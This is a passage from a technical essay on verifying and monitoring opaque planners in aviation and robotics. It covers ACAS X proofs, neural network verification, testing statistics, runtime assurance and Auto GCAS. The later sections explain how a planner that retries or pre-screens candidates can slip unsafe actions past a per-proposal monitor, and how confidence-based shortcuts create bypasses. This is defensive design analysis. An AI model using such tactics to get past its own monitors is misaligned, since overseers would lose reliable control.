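The designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign a small penalty to each advisory, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. A computer then works backwards from the end of every possible encounter and finds the expected penalty for each advisory in each state, assuming the system makes the best choices afterwards. In flight, the system looks up the nearest states in the resulting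 table, interpolates between them and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

The table's best advice is not always the safest. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near-collision is 1 in 5,000 without an advisory and 1 in 20,000 with one, the expected penalty is 2 without the advisory and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 with it, so the system gives the advisory. But if the chance is only 1 in 20,000 to begin with, the expected penalty without an advisory is 0.5, which is less than the 1-point penalty for giving one. The system therefore gives no advisory, even though one might have reduced the risk further.

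### Proving when the advice is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) investigated when the table's vertical advice is safe. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof with their methods. Instead, they worked out the positions and speeds from which each advisory prevents a near-collision, without using the table. They then compared these results with the table's advice.

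The geometry is fairly simple. Let *v* be the aircraft's vertical speed, *w* the higher speed that the advisory asks for and *a* the pilot's vertical acceleration. If the pilot does no more than the advisory requires, then *t* seconds after she responds the aircraft has climbed

h = vt + ½at² until it reaches speed w, and h = wt − (w − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

Suppose an aircraft is flying level and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The model allows the pilot five seconds to respond and assumes an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If the aircraft stays level until the pilot responds, it takes about 10.6 seconds from the advisory to climb 100 feet. It is therefore safe from a second aircraft that stays at the original altitude and comes within 500 feet horizontally after 15 seconds, because by then it has climbed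 211 feet. If the second aircraft arrives after nine seconds, the first may have climbed only 61 feet, so the advisory can't guarantee safety.

Jeannin and colleagues proved that the aircraft avoid a near-collision if every advisory is issued inside its safe region and the pilot follows it. They checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. When they compared the regions with the then-current version of ACAS X, they found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem.

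A conflict doesn't always mean that the aircraft will collide. The first safe regions require an advisory to be safe even if it never changes, but ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also worked out larger regions, in which an advisory may be unsafe on its own as long as a later one can still prevent a near-collision. An engineer can use these larger regions to tell whether a conflict is harmless or leaves no later advisory that could prevent a near-collision.

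The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) removes much of this restriction by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes independent decisions. The proofs have also become easier to produce. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a way to derive the formula for a safe region automatically.

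A safe region also needs a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that the easiest definition to understand refers to every future moment, which makes it too slow to check on an aircraft. An equivalent formula divides the space into cases and needs only simple arithmetic. Engineers can prove safety with the original definition and install the faster formula, provided they also prove that the two are equivalent.

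### Verifying the neural networks

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) reports that the 45 neural networks imitating ACAS Xu's two-gigabyte table take up 2.4 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The networks only approximate the table, so a proof about the table doesn't carry over to them.

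Each network has 300 artificial neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. If a verifier knew which neurons were outputting zero, the rest of the calculation would be linear and easy to analyse. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and non-zero outputs. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It treats the network as a set of linear equations with on-off conditions, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it can't settle the question otherwise. In the worst case, it still has to try an enormous number of combinations. Its developers tested it on ten properties of these networks.

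Later tools calculate a set that is sure to contain all the outputs for a range of inputs. If no output in that set breaks the property, the tool has proved it. These tools are often faster, but the set may be so large that the tool can't prove a true property. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, add that such tools can be hard to use on large networks, and that rounding errors sometimes undermine their proofs.

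*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks* takes a simpler approach. It rounds every input to a fixed grid before the network receives it. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the verifier can run the network on all of them. The method works for a network of any size, as long as it has few input variables, but it would be infeasible for a camera image with a million pixels. The aircraft must also round its inputs in flight, or the proof will not apply to it.

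### Why a verified network can still cause a collision

These methods can prove that a network gives the right answer in a given situation. One property in the original Reluplex work is that the network commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But the turn may come too late, or the next advisory may reverse it. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that verifiers have to include the motion of the aircraft as well as the network to guarantee that the aircraft stay apart.

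Bak and Tran tried to prove that the early ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions throughout an encounter. They made the task as easy as possible for the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards, like the computation of a safe set:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small cells.
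2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them and keep only the states in which the networks' advice leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than ten nautical miles apart, where the encounter begins.

If no states remain for any cell, the rounded system is safe. If a chain leads back to the start of an encounter, it describes a possible collision, which the researchers replayed using the original networks without rounding.

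Bak and Tran usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, a fast aircraft was approaching from behind, and the aircraft with ACAS Xu was already moving out of its path. The networks' advice to turn brought it back into that path. In another case, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision, because both values describe the same direction but are very different numbers as network inputs.

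The researchers could prove safety only for the rounded system, and only for restricted speeds. One proof applies when the aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. That is at least 590 knots, which few unmanned aircraft can reach. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet a second, the researchers found another collision when the aircraft used the original networks. A second proof took about a minute but covers only one pair of speeds, 200 feet a second for the aircraft with ACAS Xu and 185 for the other. These results concern an early prototype, and they don't show whether the original table would have given the same bad advice.

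Random testing could easily have missed these failures. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each, in which the aircraft started at different altitudes. Only seven of the 150 million encounters ended in near-collisions, so at least 93 batches had none. Most of the simulated failures involved a slow aircraft meeting a fast one, and none involved speeds close to the extremes at which the backward search found collisions.

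### How much failure-free testing proves

A perfect score still supports a limited claim. Suppose a planner fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour and its failures are independent. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λn). Testers who want to be 95% confident can rule out any rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate that remains is

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

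By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in 3,000 hours can claim with 95% confidence that the planner fails no more than once per 1,000 hours on average, but not that it never fails.

By 25 September 2025, the onboard planner had run for 656 Martian days without an anomaly that forced JPL back to fixed schedules. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/656, or about 0.5% a day, so the record alone can't rule out one such anomaly every 220 days. This bound assumes that the days are independent and that the software stayed the same, although JPL kept improving it.

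Aviation uses a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years. One failure in that time would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours flown. If the engineers corrected the fault, they would have a new version with no test hours. They couldn't delete the failure and credit the old hours to the new version, because repeating this after every failure would give any planner a perfect record.

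Simulations can run faster than real flights. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure probability above one in a billion at 99% confidence therefore takes about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. A computer that ran a million trials a second would finish in about 77 minutes.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems by sampling, without access to their code. To plan the tests for a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence, they recommend Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average in a sample can differ from the true average. To keep the difference below *ε* with a probability of at least 1 − *α*, it requires

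n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2ε²)

With *α* = 0.01 and *ε* = one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The computer that took 77 minutes for the other calculation would take about 73,000 years for this one.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials at 95% confidence, no failures | Trials at 99% confidence, no failures | Trials at 99% confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
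| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The difference is so large because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for any average, including a failure rate of 50%, where results vary much more from sample to sample. It does not use the fact that every trial succeeded. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative and may force developers to abandon safe systems. For a planner with no failures in its tests, engineers should use the simpler calculation.

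Testers also have to define a trial. Levy and Perl take their target of one failure in a billion from aviation, where it applies to hours of operation, but they test individual images in their emergency braking example. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If each image independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, the system would fail about once in 9,300 hours, which is about 100,000 times as often as the aviation target allows.

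The sampling tool RoMA needs fewer trials because it assumes that its results follow a normal distribution. It disturbs an input at random many times, records how close the network comes to a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal curve to the results. It then uses the curve to estimate how often the network would get the answer wrong, even if it never did so in the sample. On the ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1% from exact counts and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is useful for comparing networks, but an error of even 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. A few thousand samples can't confirm that the curve is accurate so far from its centre. Levy and Perl warn that the sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and falsely certify an unsafe system.

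### Simulating rare failures

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of trials by making failures more common and then correcting for this. Suppose a collision-avoidance system fails only if the pilot responds late and the sensor has a large error. If each happens independently in one encounter in 1,000, both happen together in one encounter in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about a million encounters to produce one failure.

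In importance sampling, the best-known method, engineers change the probabilities in the simulation. If they made the pilot late in half of the encounters and the sensor wrong in half, a quarter of the encounters would end in failure. To correct for the change, they multiply each result by its real probability divided by its simulated probability. For a failure, this weight is (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004. The estimated failure probability is 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million, and 1,000 simulated encounters are enough for a good estimate.

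Another method, called splitting, estimates the failure probability in stages. Engineers might first simulate encounters and save the states in which the aircraft come within 4,000 feet of each other. They then start new simulations from those states to see how many come within 2,000 feet, and so on down to a near-collision. If one in ten simulations passes each of nine stages, the estimated failure probability is one in a billion. With 1,000 simulations at each stage, the estimate takes 9,000 simulations instead of billions.

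Both methods depend heavily on the engineers' inputs. In the first example, fog might make pilots slow and sensors inaccurate at the same time. If every late response came with a large sensor error, the true failure probability would be one in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate. More simulations wouldn't reveal this mistake, because they would all use the same wrong probabilities.

The engineers also need some idea of where the failures are. If they concentrate on late pilots and bad sensors, they may miss a failure that happens with a prompt pilot and an accurate sensor, such as a turn back into another aircraft's path. Splitting has trouble finding sudden failures, because no early stage leads towards them. A jump in a network's input from −180 to +180 degrees could cause one.

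Engineers can therefore use a search like Bak and Tran's to find failures, and rare-event simulation to estimate how often they happen. Both methods test the planner in a simulator, so their results depend on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated aircraft turns faster than the real one, even a precise failure estimate of one in a billion may be wrong.

### When the results expire

A test result applies to one version of a planner, in one environment, with one mix of tasks, so an updated planner starts without a track record. Retraining can change a network's output even for inputs the engineers weren't trying to improve. When JPL updated the rover's flight software during the first test campaign, its engineers repeated a large part of their tests and looked for differences. Such regression tests can show that known problems haven't come back, but the old version's failure-free hours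 still don't count towards the new version's record.

Some kinds of evidence are easier to renew after an update. The safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues proved don't depend on the table, so engineers only have to compare them with the new advice. Engineers would have to rerun Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft after retraining, but it took only 32 minutes on a large server. Repeating three billion flight hours would take just as long as flying them the first time. Engineers who expect frequent updates should therefore prefer evidence that a computer can regenerate.

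A new environment can invalidate a test result even if nobody changes the software. Levy and Perl say that a certificate lapses as soon as conditions move materially outside those of the test. Engineers therefore need a written description of the conditions a network is meant for. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for writing one that records the range of each input and how often its different values occur.

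The frequencies matter because a planner can become less reliable when only its mix of tasks changes. Suppose the reactor's optimiser fails in 1 of every 1,000 start-up shifts and 1 of every million ordinary shifts. If 1% of shifts are start-ups, it fails in about 11 shifts per million. If the plant switches to smaller batches and half of its shifts become start-ups, it fails in about 500 per million. The failure rate is about 45 times higher, although every condition is still within its tested range.

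Engineers can prepare for a change in the mix of tasks by recording test results separately for each kind of task. If they kept only the overall score, they would have to start testing again when the mix changed. With separate results, they can estimate the new overall failure rate by multiplying each kind's failure rate by its new share of the tasks and adding up the results. They need new tests only for kinds of task that they tested too little or not at all.

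A successful planner may change the mix of activities it has to plan. Once JPL's operators trusted the onboard planner, they began to add optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has energy to spare. Chien reports that the rover successfully carried out 96% of them over more than 300 Martian days. The old plans that JPL used as test cases gave every activity a fixed place in the schedule, so they could not show how operators would use a more flexible one.

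## Monitoring execution and falling back to a simpler controller

Test results may no longer apply after a planner or its tasks change. A monitor avoids this problem by checking the system's current behaviour, whichever version of the planner is running. If the system is about to leave its safe set, the monitor switches control to a fallback controller that engineers have verified separately.

### The Simplex architecture

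In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this form of runtime assurance to 1998, when Seto and others proposed the Simplex architecture. Normally, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system, while a simpler, thoroughly verified controller stands by to take over. Lui Sha, one of the inventors, later called this approach "using simplicity to control complexity".

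Suppose an opaque planner flies a delivery drone, and the fallback controller can only brake and hover. The fallback cannot deliver parcels, but engineers can verify it without understanding how the planner chooses routes.

The standards organisation ASTM International publishes a standard form of the architecture for aircraft, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269-21. It has five parts:

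| Part | Job | In the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work, without the usual evidence that it is safe | The opaque planner |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what the trusted parts can rely on | Compares the satellite position with other sensors |
| Safety monitor | Looks for dangerous behaviour and decides who has control | Works out whether the drone can still stop in time |
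| Switch | Passes on one set of commands at a time | Connects the planner or the fallback to the motors |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Brakes and hovers |

ASTM allows a human to be the complex function or the recovery function, as when a safety pilot takes over an experimental aircraft.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 revision, everything except the planner needs the level of assurance that the planner's job would otherwise require. If a planning error could destroy the aircraft, for example, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the standard for equipment whose failure could do the same. This still saves engineers work, because these parts are much smaller and simpler than the planner.

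Every situation in which the planner operates also needs a trusted monitor that can detect the planner's misbehaviour and a trusted fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose the drone's planner can fly by day and by night, but the monitor detects obstacles with a camera that needs daylight. The engineers then have to add another sensor or forbid night flights, even if the planner flies well in the dark.

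### One decision cycle

Suppose the drone is flying north at 20 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area. In each cycle, the system does the following:

1. The sensors measure the drone's position and speed. The input manager checks that the readings are plausible. A position that has jumped 40 metres in half a second can't be right at this speed.
2. The planner sends its next command, which is to continue north at 20 metres a second.
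3. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still stop the drone inside the area if the planner kept control until the next check.
4. If it could, the switch sends the planner's command to the motors. Otherwise, the switch sends the fallback's command to brake.
5. If the fallback already has control, the monitor decides whether to return it to the planner.

A monitor can work without access to the planner's reasoning or even its commands. ASTM lets designers monitor the planner's output, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both. Monitoring only the aircraft works with any planner, but the monitor has to allow for the worst command the planner could send before the next check.

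### Where to set the switching boundary

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. ASTM therefore distinguishes the limit, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold, at which the monitor switches to the fallback. If the aircraft crosses the limit, the runtime assurance has failed, even if the planner caused the problem.

For the drone, the distance between the threshold and the limit has three parts. During the delay before braking begins, the drone keeps flying at its present speed. It then needs room to brake, and its measured position may be wrong. If *v* is the speed towards the limit, *t* the delay, *a* the braking deceleration and *e* the largest position error, the threshold must be at least this far from the limit:

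D = vt + v²/(2a) + e

At 20 m/s, the drone covers 10 metres during a delay of 0.5 seconds and another 100 metres while braking at 2 m/s². Its measured position can be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the monitor must trigger at a measured distance of 115 metres.

| Situation | Delay | Braking | Position error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 m | 100 m | 5 m | 115 m |
| Speed of 10 m/s | 5 m | 25 m | 5 m | 35 m |
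| Speed of 30 m/s | 15 m | 225 m | 5 m | 245 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 20 m | 100 m | 5 m | 125 m |
| Braking at 1.5 m/s² | 10 m | 133 m | 5 m | 148 m |

Speed matters most because braking distance grows with its square. A fixed threshold of 115 metres would be too late at 30 m/s and needlessly early at 10 m/s, so the monitor should recalculate the threshold as the speed changes.

The 115-metre figure also holds only if the drone keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for that half-second, the drone covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 110.25 metres to brake, which raises the total to 125.5 metres. An engineer who can't rule out this command has to use the larger figure.

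The delay is easy to underestimate because it has several sources. ASTM's 2017 edition counted the time to process sensor data, the time for the monitor to decide and operate the switch, and the time for the fallback to start its manoeuvre. The wait between checks also adds to it.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives a rule for monitors that predict future states. If the monitor takes a reading every *ε* seconds, finishes each check before the next reading and must leave the fallback *h* seconds to act, it must predict 2*ε* + *h* seconds ahead. One *ε* covers the time until the result arrives, and the other covers the time until the next result replaces it. The drone needs ten seconds to brake from 20 m/s, so a monitor that takes a reading every half-second must predict 11 seconds ahead.

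### Altering an action instead of replacing the controller

When the monitor switches to the fallback, the planner loses control of everything, including steering that may have been harmless. A filter based on a control barrier function leaves the planner in control but changes any command that would be unsafe.

A control barrier function *B* gives every state a number. The number is zero or more in the states where the system may operate, and negative in every unsafe state. For every state *x* in which *B(x)* is zero or more, the command must satisfy

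rate of change of B(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. *B* may therefore fall quickly while it is large, but must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it may not fall at all, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For the drone, let *B* be the distance to the limit minus the braking distance, *d* − *v*²/4, and let *α(B)* be 0.5 × *B*. If *u* is the drone's acceleration towards the limit, the condition works out as

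u ≤ B/v − 2

At 20 m/s, and ignoring the delay and the position error, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to the limit | B | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 180 m | 80 | +2 m/s² |
| 140 m | 40 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 120 m | 20 | −1 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 100 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the planner commands a constant speed at 120 metres, the filter replaces that command with the nearest permitted one, braking at 1 m/s². The planner can still steer left or right. The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues tested changed actions in a similar way, but without a proof.

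A filter intervenes more smoothly than a switch, but it relies on correct predictions of how each command will affect the aircraft, whereas a switch relies only on a fallback that is known to work. If a tailwind reduces the drone's maximum deceleration to 1.5 m/s², full braking at 100 metres is too late. The filter also can't help if the planner crashes and stops sending commands, so a drone with a filter still needs a fallback.

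The hardest part is often finding *B*. The drone's formula took one line, but for a complicated system engineers may have to train a neural network to represent *B* and then verify the network. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the work of checking it in every state grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Their solution is to check only the states the system could reach in the next few seconds, and to repeat the check as the system runs. They tried the method on a satellite rendezvous task and report that it detected violations with little extra computation. Their monitor needs no access to the controller. It issues a warning and can trigger a fallback, but it doesn't alter commands. The warning may also come in the middle of a mission, whereas a complete check would have found the faulty function before deployment.

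### Preventing fighter jets from hitting the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-known runtime assurance system in service. It protects US fighter pilots who are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or focused too hard on something else. The untrusted function it monitors is therefore the pilot. ASTM includes ground collision avoidance as a worked example in an appendix to the standard.

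Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict a collision. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to act but can override the system.

The system has to predict how much height the jet will lose during the recovery. In a simplified example, a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, and needs one second to roll level. It loses 100 metres of height during the roll. It then loses nearly 140 metres more during the 5 g pull, as it follows an arc with a radius of about a kilometre. The recovery must therefore start at least 240 metres above flat ground, and higher if the ground rises ahead or the estimate of the jet's position may be wrong.

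Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists three F-22s saved in addition to the 12 F-16s. One of the F-22 pilots had become disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

The evidence that Auto GCAS saved an aircraft is strongest when the pilot was unconscious. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard manoeuvre, and his F-16 headed for the ground. Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up as he came round. It is harder to know whether a conscious pilot would have recovered without help, so the total number of saves is partly a matter of judgement.

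DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, before the system existed. That is about 2.6 a year, and they caused 24 deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, but the number of saves alone can't confirm this. If the system saved 12 jets, its success rate would be 100% with no failures but only 67% with six. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the laboratory gives the number of failures alongside the saves.

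Two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in November and December 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These deaths may not be failures of the system, because the Air Force had only started fitting it that September and the jets may not have had it. A jet that crashed in 2001, killing a test pilot and a photographer, did not have it.

Lockheed Martin and the laboratory don't give a rate of nuisance activations either, which are recoveries the pilot didn't need. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that keeps interrupting them tempts them to override it or switch it off. Waiting until the last moment reduces nuisance activations but leaves less room for error. Brat and Pai accept that a monitor for a more serious hazard may give more false warnings. They also recommend recording the monitor's data, which would let engineers count needless takeovers as well as saves.

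Auto GCAS shows that a simple fallback can protect against a function that nobody can verify. But the conditions are favourable, because the danger is easy to define, the terrain doesn't move and climbing is nearly always safe. The system entered service on the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

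### How retries defeat a monitor

Many planners propose several actions and keep trying until one passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can undermine a monitor that tests each proposal separately. The September 2026 preprint is unreviewed. Its main proofs are short enough for a specialist to check, but it reports no trial on a real system.

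Suppose a monitor has a false-pass rate of 5%, so that it accepts one unsafe action in 20. A planner submits only unsafe actions and executes the first one that passes. If the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* actions passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This probability is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Many planners propose another plan after a rejection, so this can happen even if the planner isn't trying to deceive the monitor.

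The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the monitor makes the same error on every proposal, the probability stays at 5% however many times the planner retries. In the worst case, each error affects a different proposal, and the probabilities add up to 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. An engineer who knows only the 5% figure therefore can't tell how often a planner with unlimited retries will get an unsafe action through.

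Limiting the planner to three tries would reduce the probability to about 14%, assuming the tries are independent. But a planner can generate thousands of candidates internally and submit the one that looks most likely to pass, which counts as a single try at the monitor.

### Certifying the whole permitted set

Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor certify a set of permitted actions at once. The engineers then have to limit the probability that the set contains any action that would break the safety constraint or leave the fallback unable to work. The planner may choose any action in the set, however many candidates it evaluates.

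Suppose the drone measures its distance to the limit as 60 metres, with an error of at most 5 metres. At any speed up to 13.8 m/s, it can still stop in time after a half-second delay. The monitor calculates this maximum speed before it receives any proposals. However many speeds the planner then proposes, the monitor rejects those above the maximum, and the rest are safe as long as the position error is within 5 metres. Proposing more speeds doesn't make a larger position error more likely.

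Wan and colleagues prove that this condition, a limit on the chance that the permitted set contains an unsafe action, is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every planner. A planner that knows everything, including the true state and the monitor's mistakes, can choose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, and no planner can execute an unsafe proposal when the set contains none. The worst planner's chance of executing an unsafe proposal therefore equals the chance that the set contains an unsafe action. The condition isn't strictly necessary for avoiding accidents, because an action the monitor should have rejected may still turn out well.

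Barrier filters and the shields described earlier already work with permitted sets, so they withstand retries as long as their state information and model are correct.

The result also needs a no-bypass condition. The system may execute the planner's action only if that action is in the permitted set, and must otherwise use the fallback. The planner must have no other way to affect the equipment. In the reactor, a planner that could change the cooling pump's speed limit would have a bypass, even if the monitor checked every valve command correctly.

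A rule in the monitor itself can also create a bypass. For example, if the monitor skips part of its check whenever the planner reports high confidence, a faulty planner that always reports high confidence will never be fully checked. However, letting the planner narrow the set of permitted actions is harmless, because it cannot add actions to the set.

### The risk over a whole flight

A small risk at each decision can add up. Let *αₜ* be an upper bound on the probability that the permitted set at time *t* contains an unsafe action, whatever has happened before. Let *η* be an upper bound on the probability that the fallback and the rest of the design fail even though every permitted set was correct. Wan and colleagues show that over *T* decisions

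probability of a violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

A drone that makes two decisions a second makes 7,200 in an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a faulty permitted set, the bound is 0.72% per hour, plus *η*. To reduce the 0.72% to one in a million, engineers would need a risk of about 1.4 in ten billion at each decision. The bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, so the true risk may be much lower.

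Engineers can often get a better bound by treating the flight as a whole. The monitor keeps a range of states that the drone might be in, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the monitor calculates exactly which actions are safe, this step adds no risk. The bound is then Γ + *η*, where Γ is the probability that the true state ever leaves the range during the flight. The engineers have to prove only one statement about the position estimate, such as that the probability of its error ever exceeding 5 metres in an hour is at most one in a million.

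This statement must cover all the measurements together. Wan and colleagues give the example of 13 quantities, each with a 95% range. If the errors are independent, all 13 are inside their ranges only 51% of the time. A general correction raises this to at least 95%. For normally distributed errors, it widens each range from about 1.96 to 2.89 standard deviations, so the drone has to keep further from the limit.

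None of these terms refers to a particular planner, so the bound stays the same if engineers retrain the planner, replace it or even change it during the flight. A worse planner would make more proposals outside the permitted set, so the fallback would take over more often and the drone would deliver fewer parcels.

Wan and colleagues conclude that a new planner needs no new safety argument as long as the monitor and fallback stay the same. Brat and Pai are more cautious and want developers to assure the planner as usual, because it may interact with the monitor in unforeseen ways. Their caution is sensible in practice, since the theorem assumes that nobody has overlooked a bypass and that the fallback's certificate is correct. The theorem also covers only one monitor on one path to the equipment. A plant that guards its feed valve and cooling valve with two separate monitors would need further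 analysis.

### States that the monitor can't tell apart

No monitor design can make up for information that the sensors don't provide. Suppose the drone is about to land at night, and its camera gives the same picture whether the landing pad is empty or somebody is lying on it. If the monitor permits the landing 99% of the time when the pad is empty, it will also permit it 99% of the time when someone is there.

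Wan and colleagues state this as an inequality. Let *α* be the probability that the permitted set contains an unsafe action when the pad is occupied, and *β* the probability that the monitor refuses a safe landing when the pad is empty. Let *δ* measure how well the observations distinguish the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if a single observation always settles the matter. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

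If *δ* is 0, a monitor can't be both reliable and useful. A heat sensor might raise *δ* to 0.9, but a monitor that refuses 5% of safe landings would then still permit at least 5% of dangerous ones. Better software can't lower that minimum using the same observations.

The drone can still be safe despite this result. Engineers could fence the pad before the flight to rule out the dangerous state, or the drone could choose an action that is safe in both states, such as landing somewhere else. If there is no such action, the monitor must hand over to the fallback. But engineers shouldn't expect a better monitor to determine from identical pictures whether the pad is empty.

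### When there is no safe fallback

Critics can object that many systems have no safe state to fall back to. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and shutting down a machine can be more dangerous than leaving it running.

A system that can't stop may still have a safe manoeuvre. At 20 m/s and a 30-degree bank, a fixed-wing drone flies in a circle with a radius of about 71 metres. It can therefore turn away from a limit, as long as the monitor leaves room for the turn, the delay and the position error. The drone can circle only until its fuel runs out, so the fallback must also include a place to land.

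In other cases, engineers can choose an operation in which a crude fallback is acceptable. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German project for delivering air cargo over unpopulated areas. If the aircraft leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight. Losing the aircraft is expensive, but ending the flight keeps it from flying over a town. The same fallback would be unacceptable for an aircraft carrying passengers.

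If neither a safe manoeuvre nor an acceptable loss exists for part of a mission, ASTM's coverage rule excludes that part from the planner's operation. Engineers who still want the planner to handle that part have to use another method, such as checking the finished plan before execution, and can't claim that runtime assurance protects it.

### When the monitor shares sensors with the planner

A monitor can make the same mistake as the planner if both rely on the same sensor. If the satellite receiver places the drone 50 metres too far south, the planner will keep the drone flying north for too long and the monitor will trigger 50 metres too late. The fallback will brake correctly, but the drone will still cross the limit.

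Brat and Pai therefore recommend that a fault that makes the planner fail should not also disable the monitor or the fallback. This includes faults in power supplies and computers as well as sensors. A separate position sensor must also work on a different principle from the planner's, since a jammer can affect two satellite receivers at once.

Where full separation is too expensive or heavy, the input manager can look for contradictions between measurements. ASTM describes comparing independent measurements using a known model of how the aircraft moves. A sudden jump of 40 metres is easy to catch, but an error that grows by half a metre a second is much harder because each new position looks plausible. After a minute, the error reaches 30 metres. The input manager could detect this slower error by comparing the satellite position with one calculated from the drone's speed and heading, unless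 wind causes a similar difference.

The inequality also applies here. If a faulty sensor produces the same readings as a healthy one in a different place, no monitor that uses only those readings can distinguish the two cases. The engineers then need another sensor or a larger margin.

### When switching creates new hazards

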